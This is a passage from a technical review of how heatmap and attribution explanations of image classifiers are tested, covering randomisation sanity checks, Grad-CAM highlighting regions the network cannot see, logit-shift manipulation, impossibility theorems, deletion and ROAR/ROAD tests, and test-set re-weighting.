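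Finance has the same problem with rare losses. Deo tested how well different methods could reconstruct the conditions behind losses so large that they occur only once in a thousand cases. With samples of 250 to 1,000 cases, the method that re-used observed cases had none that extreme to use. Deo instead stretches the observed cases into more extreme ones while preserving which combinations of risks are most likely to cause a large loss. This works in finance because a formula gives the loss for any scenario. A classifier can also label an invented photograph, but nobody has recorded its true label, so the error rate remains unknown. Inventing cases also brings back the outliers that Bachoc and colleagues set out to avoid.

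The analyst's choice of population can also affect how fair a model looks. On the income data, Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes compared how often a model predicted a high income for women and for men. Raising the average capital gain brought the two rates closer together, although the model had not changed. They altered the records rather than re-weighting them, but someone who wants a model to look fair could choose weights for that purpose. A claim about a re-weighted population should therefore come with the reason for choosing that population and the results for the original test set.

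Finally, re-weighting cannot explain a single decision. The network classifies the image (0.5, 2) as "wolf" whether the image's weight is 0.08 or 0.28, and no curve can show whether the animal or the snow led to that classification.

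## Does the explanation follow the model?

An explanation of a network should change if and only if the network's reasoning changes. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers use extreme cases. *Unifying VXAI* describes two kinds of test. One kind replaces a network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and checks that the maps change. The other alters a network without affecting its outputs and checks that the maps stay the same.

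### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from output to input, and computed a new map at each step. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network can only guess on new images, so its map for a test image should differ from the map of a properly trained network.

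They used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and two smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity between maps in several ways. Rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree in how they rank the pixels, and they computed it with and without the signs of the values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps. A third measure compares the directions of their edges.

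Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and the team judged that Grad-CAM passed too. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised, and guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than plain gradients did, because its maps on Inception stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

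Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. In their maps of a bird, the outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The two-pixel network shows how this can happen. Suppose we replace the wolf weights in its final layer, 1 and 2, with the random values −1 and 0.5. For the image (0.5, 2), a dim animal beside bright snow, the results are:

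| | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf score | 2.25 | −1 |
| Gradient | (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, −0.25) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.25, 2) | (−0.25, −0.75) |
| Grad-CAM | (0.25, 2) | (0, 0) |

All three maps change. But if the display software drops the signs, integrated gradients still ranks the snow above the animal, because it multiplies the gradients by each pixel's distance from black, and the snow is brighter. The plain gradient lacks this factor and now ranks the animal first.

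Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of integrated gradients, had already raised this point against an earlier paper by the same team. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly's reply, traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. The team had taken absolute values and included pixels whose attribution is zero for any network. With a black baseline, these are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. The shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1.

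When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Two random maps multiplied by the same image correlate about as strongly, so this value reflects the image, not the network. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They conceded that people look at pictures rather than correlations, and that a careless display can lose the information that distinguishes the two networks. The full version by Adebayo and colleagues reports the correlation with and without the signs.

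### Edges without training

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in a photograph. The detector uses no network or training data, but its output closely resembles maps from guided backpropagation. Someone who expects the network to rely on the bird may therefore accept an outline of the bird as evidence that it does.

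A single convolutional layer with random filters can produce the same effect. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, such as clear sky, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the gradient changes too and the edge shows up in the map.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that, besides guided backpropagation, six other methods with modified backward passes fail the weight test, including layer-wise relevance propagation. DeepLIFT was the only method of this type that passed. The paper also gives a mathematical reason for guided backpropagation's failure. A backward pass multiplies a signal by one matrix per layer. If the modified rules leave no negative entries in these matrices, their product approaches a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, so the final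 map has almost the same shape whatever the starting signal.

For example, if two classes have starting signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each of three layers multiplies the signal by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the results are (14, 13) and (13, 14). The maps for the two classes are nearly identical, even though their starting signals don't overlap.

### Does a failed test depend on the task?

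In most ImageNet photographs and all the digit images, the only prominent object also determines the label. A random network may respond to that object because it stands out. If the trained network's correct map also shows the object, the two maps will look alike even if the method works perfectly.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's map. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one.

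In another experiment, the researchers added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digit images. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. They also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The maps of a network trained to about 77% accuracy concentrated on the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps covered both.

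These experiments show that maps from guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but they consist mainly of examples, so they don't establish how often this happens. On an ordinary photograph with one object, the map may still look the same whether or not the network is trained, so a user can't take it as evidence of training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) similarly argues that a failed test applies to a particular combination of method, network and task, and doesn't show that the method ignores the weights in general.

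Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model. They are concerned that, on a suitable task, both methods pass the test, which then gives no reason to prefer either.

### Why random noise gets the best score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on a test that randomises the network's weights. The same methods clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients on a test that blurs the highest-ranked parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. The researchers found two reasons why the weight test might rank the methods wrongly.

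One is that noise lowers the similarity scores. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the two maps vary independently, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks are themselves noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

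Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, signals can bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

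Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. The team proves that if two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron, and one group is at least ten times as active, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of overtaking a positive contribution from the more active one. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually remain prominent in the map.

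Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test should be used only to check whether a map responds to randomisation. Ranking methods by how much their maps change can favour noisy maps over faithful ones. They acknowledge that their comparison test is also imperfect, because blurred patches make a photograph look unnatural.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions of the weight test. The smooth version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, so that noise has less effect on the score. The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. Instead it computes

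score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy here measures how widely the values in a map are spread over a histogram. It is low if most pixels have similar values and high if every value is equally common. The reasoning is that a random network has learned nothing, so its map should be more disordered than a trained network's.

The new versions changed the results considerably. Averaging raised the similarity scores of gradients and SmoothGrad but hardly affected guided backpropagation, so the methods differed less. On VGG, for example, the largest gap in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34. With the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original finding. No method was consistently the best, and in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

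Hedström and colleagues checked the tests by measuring whether each gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74. The improvement is modest and often within the margin of error. All the explanation methods changed to some extent when the network became random, so they all passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

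The weight test can therefore expose a method that returns the same map for any network, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is right. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat the test as necessary but not sufficient.

Researchers still use the test but choose its measurements more carefully. *Playing the Network Backward* reports rank correlation and edge directions but omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite image classifiers, uses the efficient version of the test.

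*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It tests a vision transformer that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, the new map's cosine similarity to the old one was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places.

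Some results are hard to attribute to the measurements. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three layers of VGG left the maps of one method, SplitLRP, almost identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and an edge similarity of about 0.99. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure after randomisation. But those three layers turn the features into class scores, so a map that hardly responds to them can't explain why one class beat another.

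### Heat where the network cannot look

Grad-CAM passed the original randomisation tests, but it can highlight parts of a photograph that have no influence on the network. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* with a modified VGG whose last convolutional layer had a grid of 14 by 14 cells. They set all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer to zero and kept them at zero throughout training.

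The blind area in the photograph covers less of the image than the nine rows of cells do, because the cells just above those rows depend on pixels further down. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output. The network still worked well, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

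The team then made 200 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. Half combined pieces of two real photographs and half came from an image generator. For each heatmap, they squared the values, added them up and took the square root, once for the blind strip and once for the whole map. The table gives the strip's result as a percentage of the whole map's. A correct map would score 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score about 49.

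| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because of the squaring, a score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the sum of squares lies in the blind strip, not 22.7% of the total heat. That is still enough to mark an animal that the network can't see.

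This happens because every method in the table except HiResCAM gives each feature map a single weight. If a feature map for fur helps the network in the upper part of the image, its positive weight also applies to the lower part, so any fur there lights up too. HiResCAM gives the disconnected cells weights of zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights, in which they disconnect half of the image. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the disconnected half. This is partly because the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the final ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which makes the average positive. Because the theorem is about an average, it doesn't show that every such network gives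 a misleading map. It also doesn't cover trained networks, for which the evidence comes from the modified VGG.

HiResCAM scores perfectly, but its enlarged map is blank over 61% of the photograph, and only 24% of the photograph cannot affect the network's output. The other 37% can influence the cells above it. The map's values are correct for the cells, but someone who lays the map over the photograph might wrongly conclude that everything below the top two fifths has no effect on the output.

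### Different maps for the same probabilities

Maps can also differ between networks that behave identically. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with the same outputs. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes values from −1 to 0, with its first layer adjusted to compensate. Their gradients are the same, but gradient times input gives different maps. Integrated gradients also gives different maps if the baseline is zero for both networks, because zero is black for one and white for the other. If the baseline is a black image for both, the integrated gradients maps are the same.

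The two-pixel network behaves the same way. If we subtract 3 from every brightness and let the first layer add it back, the image (0.5, 2) becomes (−2.5, −1). The gradient is still (0.5, 1.5), but gradient times input changes from (0.25, 3) to (−1.25, −1.5). The snow's large positive attribution is now negative, and the animal's is nearly as large in magnitude.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a more general problem with maps of a single logit. Let f_i(x) be the logit of class i, and let g(x) be any function of the image. If we add g(x) to every logit, the probability of class i becomes

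exp(f_i + g) / sum over j of exp(f_j + g) = exp(f_i) / sum over j of exp(f_j)

because the factor exp(g) appears in every term and cancels. All the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. But the gradient of the logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g, and since g can be any differentiable function, the new gradient can point anywhere.

In the two-pixel network, let g be −4 m2, where m2 is the mean of the second feature map. Adding it to both scores gives:

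| | Original | With −4 m2 added to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf score | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Husky score | 1.65 | −0.35 |
| Probability of "wolf" | 65% | 65% |
| Gradient of wolf score | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.25, 2) | (0.25, 0) |
| Wolf class activation map | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 0) |
| Wolf map minus husky map | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The altered network relies on snow exactly as much as before, but its class activation map and integrated gradients mark only the animal, so an engineer looking for the shortcut would not find it in either.

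The maps describe the wolf score correctly, and that score has changed. But a single logit contains a part that has no effect on the decision. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes this part, as the last row of the table shows. Differentiating the probability also removes it, although probability gradients shrink towards zero when the network is very confident.

Probability gradients are not completely reliable either, because two networks that behave almost identically can have quite different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapid ripple in a function can have steep slopes. For example, a wave that changes the training loss by at most 0.001 can change the slope of the loss by 1 if it oscillates fast enough.

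It is less clear how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Gradients of ordinary networks usually look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit acts partly as a measure of how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs and added a penalty that strengthens this property. The maps became clearer, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

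They found that the gradients of the specially trained networks were better at identifying pixels a standard network didn't need than the standard network's own gradients were. A map that looks good and predicts well may therefore reflect the kind of images in the data more than the network under study. They advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier unless its training encouraged this property.

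### Manipulated maps

Someone could exploit these weaknesses. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering an image classifier without changing its output probabilities. The alteration strongly distorted heatmaps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about gradients in theory.

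The problem extends beyond the softmax function. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work in which Heo and colleagues retrained networks to make their Grad-CAM maps unreliable. According to Srinivas and Fleuret, such changes need not affect how well a network classifies. Ghorbani and colleagues altered the photograph instead of the network, and found changes too small for a person to notice that kept the predicted label but produced a different map. This result is harder to interpret, because the network may have reached the same label in a different way.

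So an auditor who receives a network and its heatmaps from a company with an interest in the outcome can't trust the heatmaps without checking them. Computing new maps from the probabilities, or from differences between logits, would remove the effect of the logit shift, but some other kinds of manipulation would still work.

### Re-weighting and the choice of sample

Re-weighting a test set meets both parts of the requirement almost automatically. The weights depend only on the recorded variables of the cases, and the rest of the calculation uses only the network's outputs and the true labels, so no setting of the method can make a curve follow the edges in a photograph. Randomising the network changes its predictions and therefore the curves, while adding the same function to every logit leaves the predictions and the curves unchanged.

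The same property means the method can't detect differences between classifiers that don't show up in the test set. In the four toy images from before, the animal's brightness is always 0.5 and the background's is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The original network labels the last two "wolf". A different classifier might label an image "wolf" whenever the background is more than three times as bright as the animal. Its threshold on these images is 1.5, so it gives them the same labels as the original network and has the same error rate under any weights.

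But the two classifiers work differently. For an animal of brightness 1 against a background of brightness 2, the original network predicts "wolf" and the other predicts "husky". Their gradients differ even on the original four images, because the animal's brightness doesn't affect the gap between the original network's scores but directly affects the other classifier's decision. Re-weighting could distinguish them only if the test set included images with animals of different brightness.

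The results also depend on which test cases are chosen. The original network misclassifies only the third toy image. Without that image, the error rate is zero under every possible set of weights, so a curve drawn from the remaining three images shows no errors.

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied a decision-maker who publishes a sample of past cases as evidence of fairness. They showed that such a sample can make an unfair system look fair, and that outsiders would find the deception difficult to detect, both in theory and in experiments. They did not study re-weighting, but a re-weighting curve computed from a sample biased in this way would reflect the same bias. The safest protection is for the auditor to draw the sample independently from the full records, since no calculation on a published sample can show what its publisher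 left out.

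## Can an explanation predict the model's behaviour on other inputs?

An engineer who learns that the snow matters to the wolf score will usually assume that changing the snow would change the score. That is a prediction about a photograph the network has not yet seen, and people act on such predictions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Anyone who relaxes a rule on that basis is using the attribution to predict the result of a trial that nobody has run.

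They concentrate on two common tasks. One is recourse, such as working out whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some quantity to improve the chance of approval. The other is finding spurious features, for example whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted disease. Both depend on how the output responds when one feature changes and the rest stay the same.

### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

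Suppose a user sees only the attributions for one image and must decide whether the score would rise or fall if a certain pixel became brighter. The user may apply any rule, including a random one. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by two numbers. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right among all networks whose score would rise, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right among all those whose score would fall. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rise" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so the two numbers add up to 1 in each case.

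Their main theorem is that no rule can achieve a total above 1 if the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

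The theorem also has two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The set of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear shape further away. ReLU networks meet this second condition unless they are very small.

A few one-pixel functions show why the theorem holds. Suppose the score depends only on the snow pixel, whose brightness is 2, and the baseline is black, with brightness 0. Completeness then requires the pixel's attribution to equal the score at 2 minus the score at 0.

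| Score as the snow gets brighter | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Attribution | Effect of slightly brighter snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily by 1 per unit | 0 | 2 | 2 | Score rises |
| Rises to 3 at brightness 1, then falls by 1 per unit | 0 | 2 | 2 | Score falls |
| Rises to 2 at brightness 1, then stays there | 0 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Falls from 1 to 0 at brightness 1, then rises by 1 per unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | Score rises |

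The first three networks have the same attribution, but each responds differently. The last network has an attribution of zero, although its score is as sensitive to the snow as the first network's. By linearity, the argument also holds for images with many pixels, because adding separate functions of the other pixels doesn't change the snow's attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some network has both.

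This is a worst-case result. It shows that the user can't rely on the attributions without knowing something more about the network, though the attributions of a particular trained network may still be useful. The problem also arises outside contrived cases. The team considered the simple family of functions ax^n − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 had the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of the functions.

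The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient depends only on the function close to the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it answers the question correctly if the change is small enough. In the table, the gradients are 1, −1, 0 and 1, which match the last column. The theorem doesn't cover class activation maps either, because Grad-CAM is not complete in general and the original method divides the score among the cells of a feature map instead of the input pixels. But a method the theorem doesn't cover may still predict badly.

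### Trained networks on eight datasets

Attributions might work better on networks trained in practice than the theorem suggests. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three were image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They checked whether they could predict from the attributions which direction raised the output, and which features had an unusually large effect.

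In almost every experiment, predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks there were simple enough for a local slope to hold over a wider range. On the images, every method was close to chance.

The image results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they seem. Each test changed a single pixel, and the experiment sampled only ten pixels per image. People who look at a heatmap usually want to know what would happen if a whole region changed, which the experiment didn't test.

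### Querying the network instead

A user with access to the network can change the input and run it again. For the four functions in the table, raising the brightness from 2 to 2.1 gives scores of 2.1, 1.9, 2 and 1.1, and finding each score takes one extra evaluation.

A guarantee over a range of changes takes more evaluations and a limit on how steeply the output can change, since a narrow spike could otherwise lie between the tested points. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many evaluations are needed for a watermark of ten pixels. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether altering the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Testing about 20,000 random changes would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never give a false positive. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so random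 testing is impractical for a whole photograph. It works best when the user already has a specific suspicion.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers also use queries to compare heatmaps. The deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the class probability falls. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, who credit both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues, define them as averages over an image with N pixels:

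deletion = (1/N) × sum over k of p(image without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/N) × sum over k of p(blank image with the top k pixels restored)

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, so two maps with quite different values get the same scores if their rankings match.

The two-pixel network gives the image (0.5, 2) a 65% probability of being a wolf. Blackening the snow lowers this to 40%, and then blackening the animal has no effect. A map that ranks the snow first therefore scores 0.40 on deletion and 0.65 on insertion, while a map that ranks the animal first scores 0.52 on both. The snow-first map correctly gets the better score on both tests.

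The effect of covering part of an image depends on what replaces the pixels. If the replacement is white, with a brightness of 2, covering the snow has no effect because the snow is already that bright. Covering the animal raises the wolf probability to 83%. This increase comes from adding the white patch rather than removing the animal, because the network responds to white as it does to snow.

The deletion and insertion tests can also disagree. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared maps for networks that outline objects. A method that masks regions and measures the effect did best on deletion, which is unsurprising because the test does much the same thing. A method that averages gradients, as Grad-CAM does, did best on insertion, and the team notes that this test tends to favour broad maps.

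Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps that do well on both tests. These maps are quick to compute, but their good scores are weaker evidence of quality, because the second network also learned to fit any flaws in the tests.

### Retraining after removal

If a network's score falls when half of a photograph is blanked out, the network may have lost evidence it needed, or it may be reacting to a picture unlike any in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore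 still there, and the drop came largely from the unfamiliar input.

Hooker and colleagues developed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, on three large image collections, training five networks each time.

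Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR also has a drawback, because it tests newly trained networks rather than the one the maps explain. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on snow, and a correct map marks the snow. Once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to tell wolves from huskies by their faces and may be just as accurate, in which case the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed. But they argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network.

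### Masks that give away the answer

The shape or position of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, if the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map leads the test to blank out the object, but a retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the blank patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the test gives the map a poor score even though the map correctly located the object.

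Rong, Leemann and colleagues found the same effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images showing only which pixels a map had selected. For one method, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the photographs.

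Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the gaps less conspicuously. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four that share a side with it by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12, then adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the averages depend on one another, so the method solves for them all together.

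Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. One version of integrated gradients was the best of its family in one order and the worst in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became largely unnecessary, because the rankings were similar with and without it, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

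### Blurring a map improves its score

Neither ROAR nor ROAD solves the problem completely. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heatmaps without using the network or the photographs. Blurring can't add information about the network, so a test of faithfulness shouldn't systematically reward it. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81.

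This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble one another. A picture with scattered gaps can still be classified, but a solid gap can hide a whole bird's head. In a test on bird photographs, pixels were removed without using any information about a network. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

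Song and colleagues found that the smoothness of a map explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Smoothness may partly explain the success of the two SmoothGrad relatives, which tend to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed. It may also help Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth because its grid is coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method under ROAR, and that smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

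Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a map scores higher on ROAR because it doesn't depend on the model. A model may rely on either of two features, but only the first determines the true label. One map always marks the feature the model relies on, while the other always marks the first feature. ROAR scores the second map higher because removing the first feature always destroys the information about the label. The test measures what information the data contain, which can differ from what the network uses.

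### How the test changes the ranking in breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how such choices affect a medical application. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three paint over the patch, one with a value darker than anything in the scans, one with a value brighter than anything in them, and one with the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer so that the other patches can't use information from it. The table gives deletion scores for some of the methods, and lower is better.

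| Method | Very dark | Very bright | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the attention of successive layers and weights it by gradients, is just ahead of Grad-CAM in the first column and behind it in the next two. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this reversal may be due to chance. The first and last columns differ much more clearly. With very dark patches, every method scored about the same as a random order, so a researcher using only that test might have concluded that none of the maps was any good. With attention masking, the best methods were far ahead of random, and HiResCAM was clearly behind Grad-CAM.

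The choice of class mattered as well. Some attention maps show where information flows without referring to any particular class, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test that tracks one class's probability. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and it fell from joint first to last among the methods, ahead of only the random order, which suggests that much of its advantage came from explaining a specific class.

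The transformer was right on only 57% of the scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful to a weak model too, but they leave open whether the ranking would be the same for a stronger one. Attention masking has no direct equivalent in a convolutional network, so tests of those networks still have to replace the removed parts of the image with something.

### Real cases and their correlations

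Re-weighting a test set avoids strange inputs because it creates no artificial cases. It also preserves the correlations between variables as far as possible, which Bachoc and colleagues consider an advantage. But this is also a drawback, because correlated variables move together when the weights change.

The backgrounds of the four toy images have brightnesses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a ranger recorded the snow depth at each place as 0, 1, 2 and 3 decimetres. The network doesn't receive these depths as input. Raising the mean depth from 1.5 to 2 gives the images the same weights as raising the mean brightness by the same amount, so the share of "wolf" predictions rises from 50% to 70% in both cases. The curves therefore can't show that the network uses the brightness rather than the recorded depth.

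The method allows such columns by design, since the stressed variable doesn't have to be an input to the model. It can even be the true label. A little calculus shows what the curves measure. Where a curve passes through the original mean, its slope is

slope = covariance(variable, prediction) / variance(variable)

This is also the slope of an ordinary regression line that predicts the model's output from that variable alone. For the toy images the slope is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, which matches a rise of 20 percentage points when the mean increases by 0.5. A re-weighting curve therefore shows an association between a variable and the predictions, which may exist even if the model does not use the variable.

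Bachoc and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the curves show which variables to raise or lower to change a decision. But changing the recorded snow depth would not alter any prediction. If two variables are only partly correlated, an analyst can raise the mean of one and hold the other's fixed, though this usually makes the weights more unequal. If the variables are identical, as here, no weights can change one mean without changing the other.

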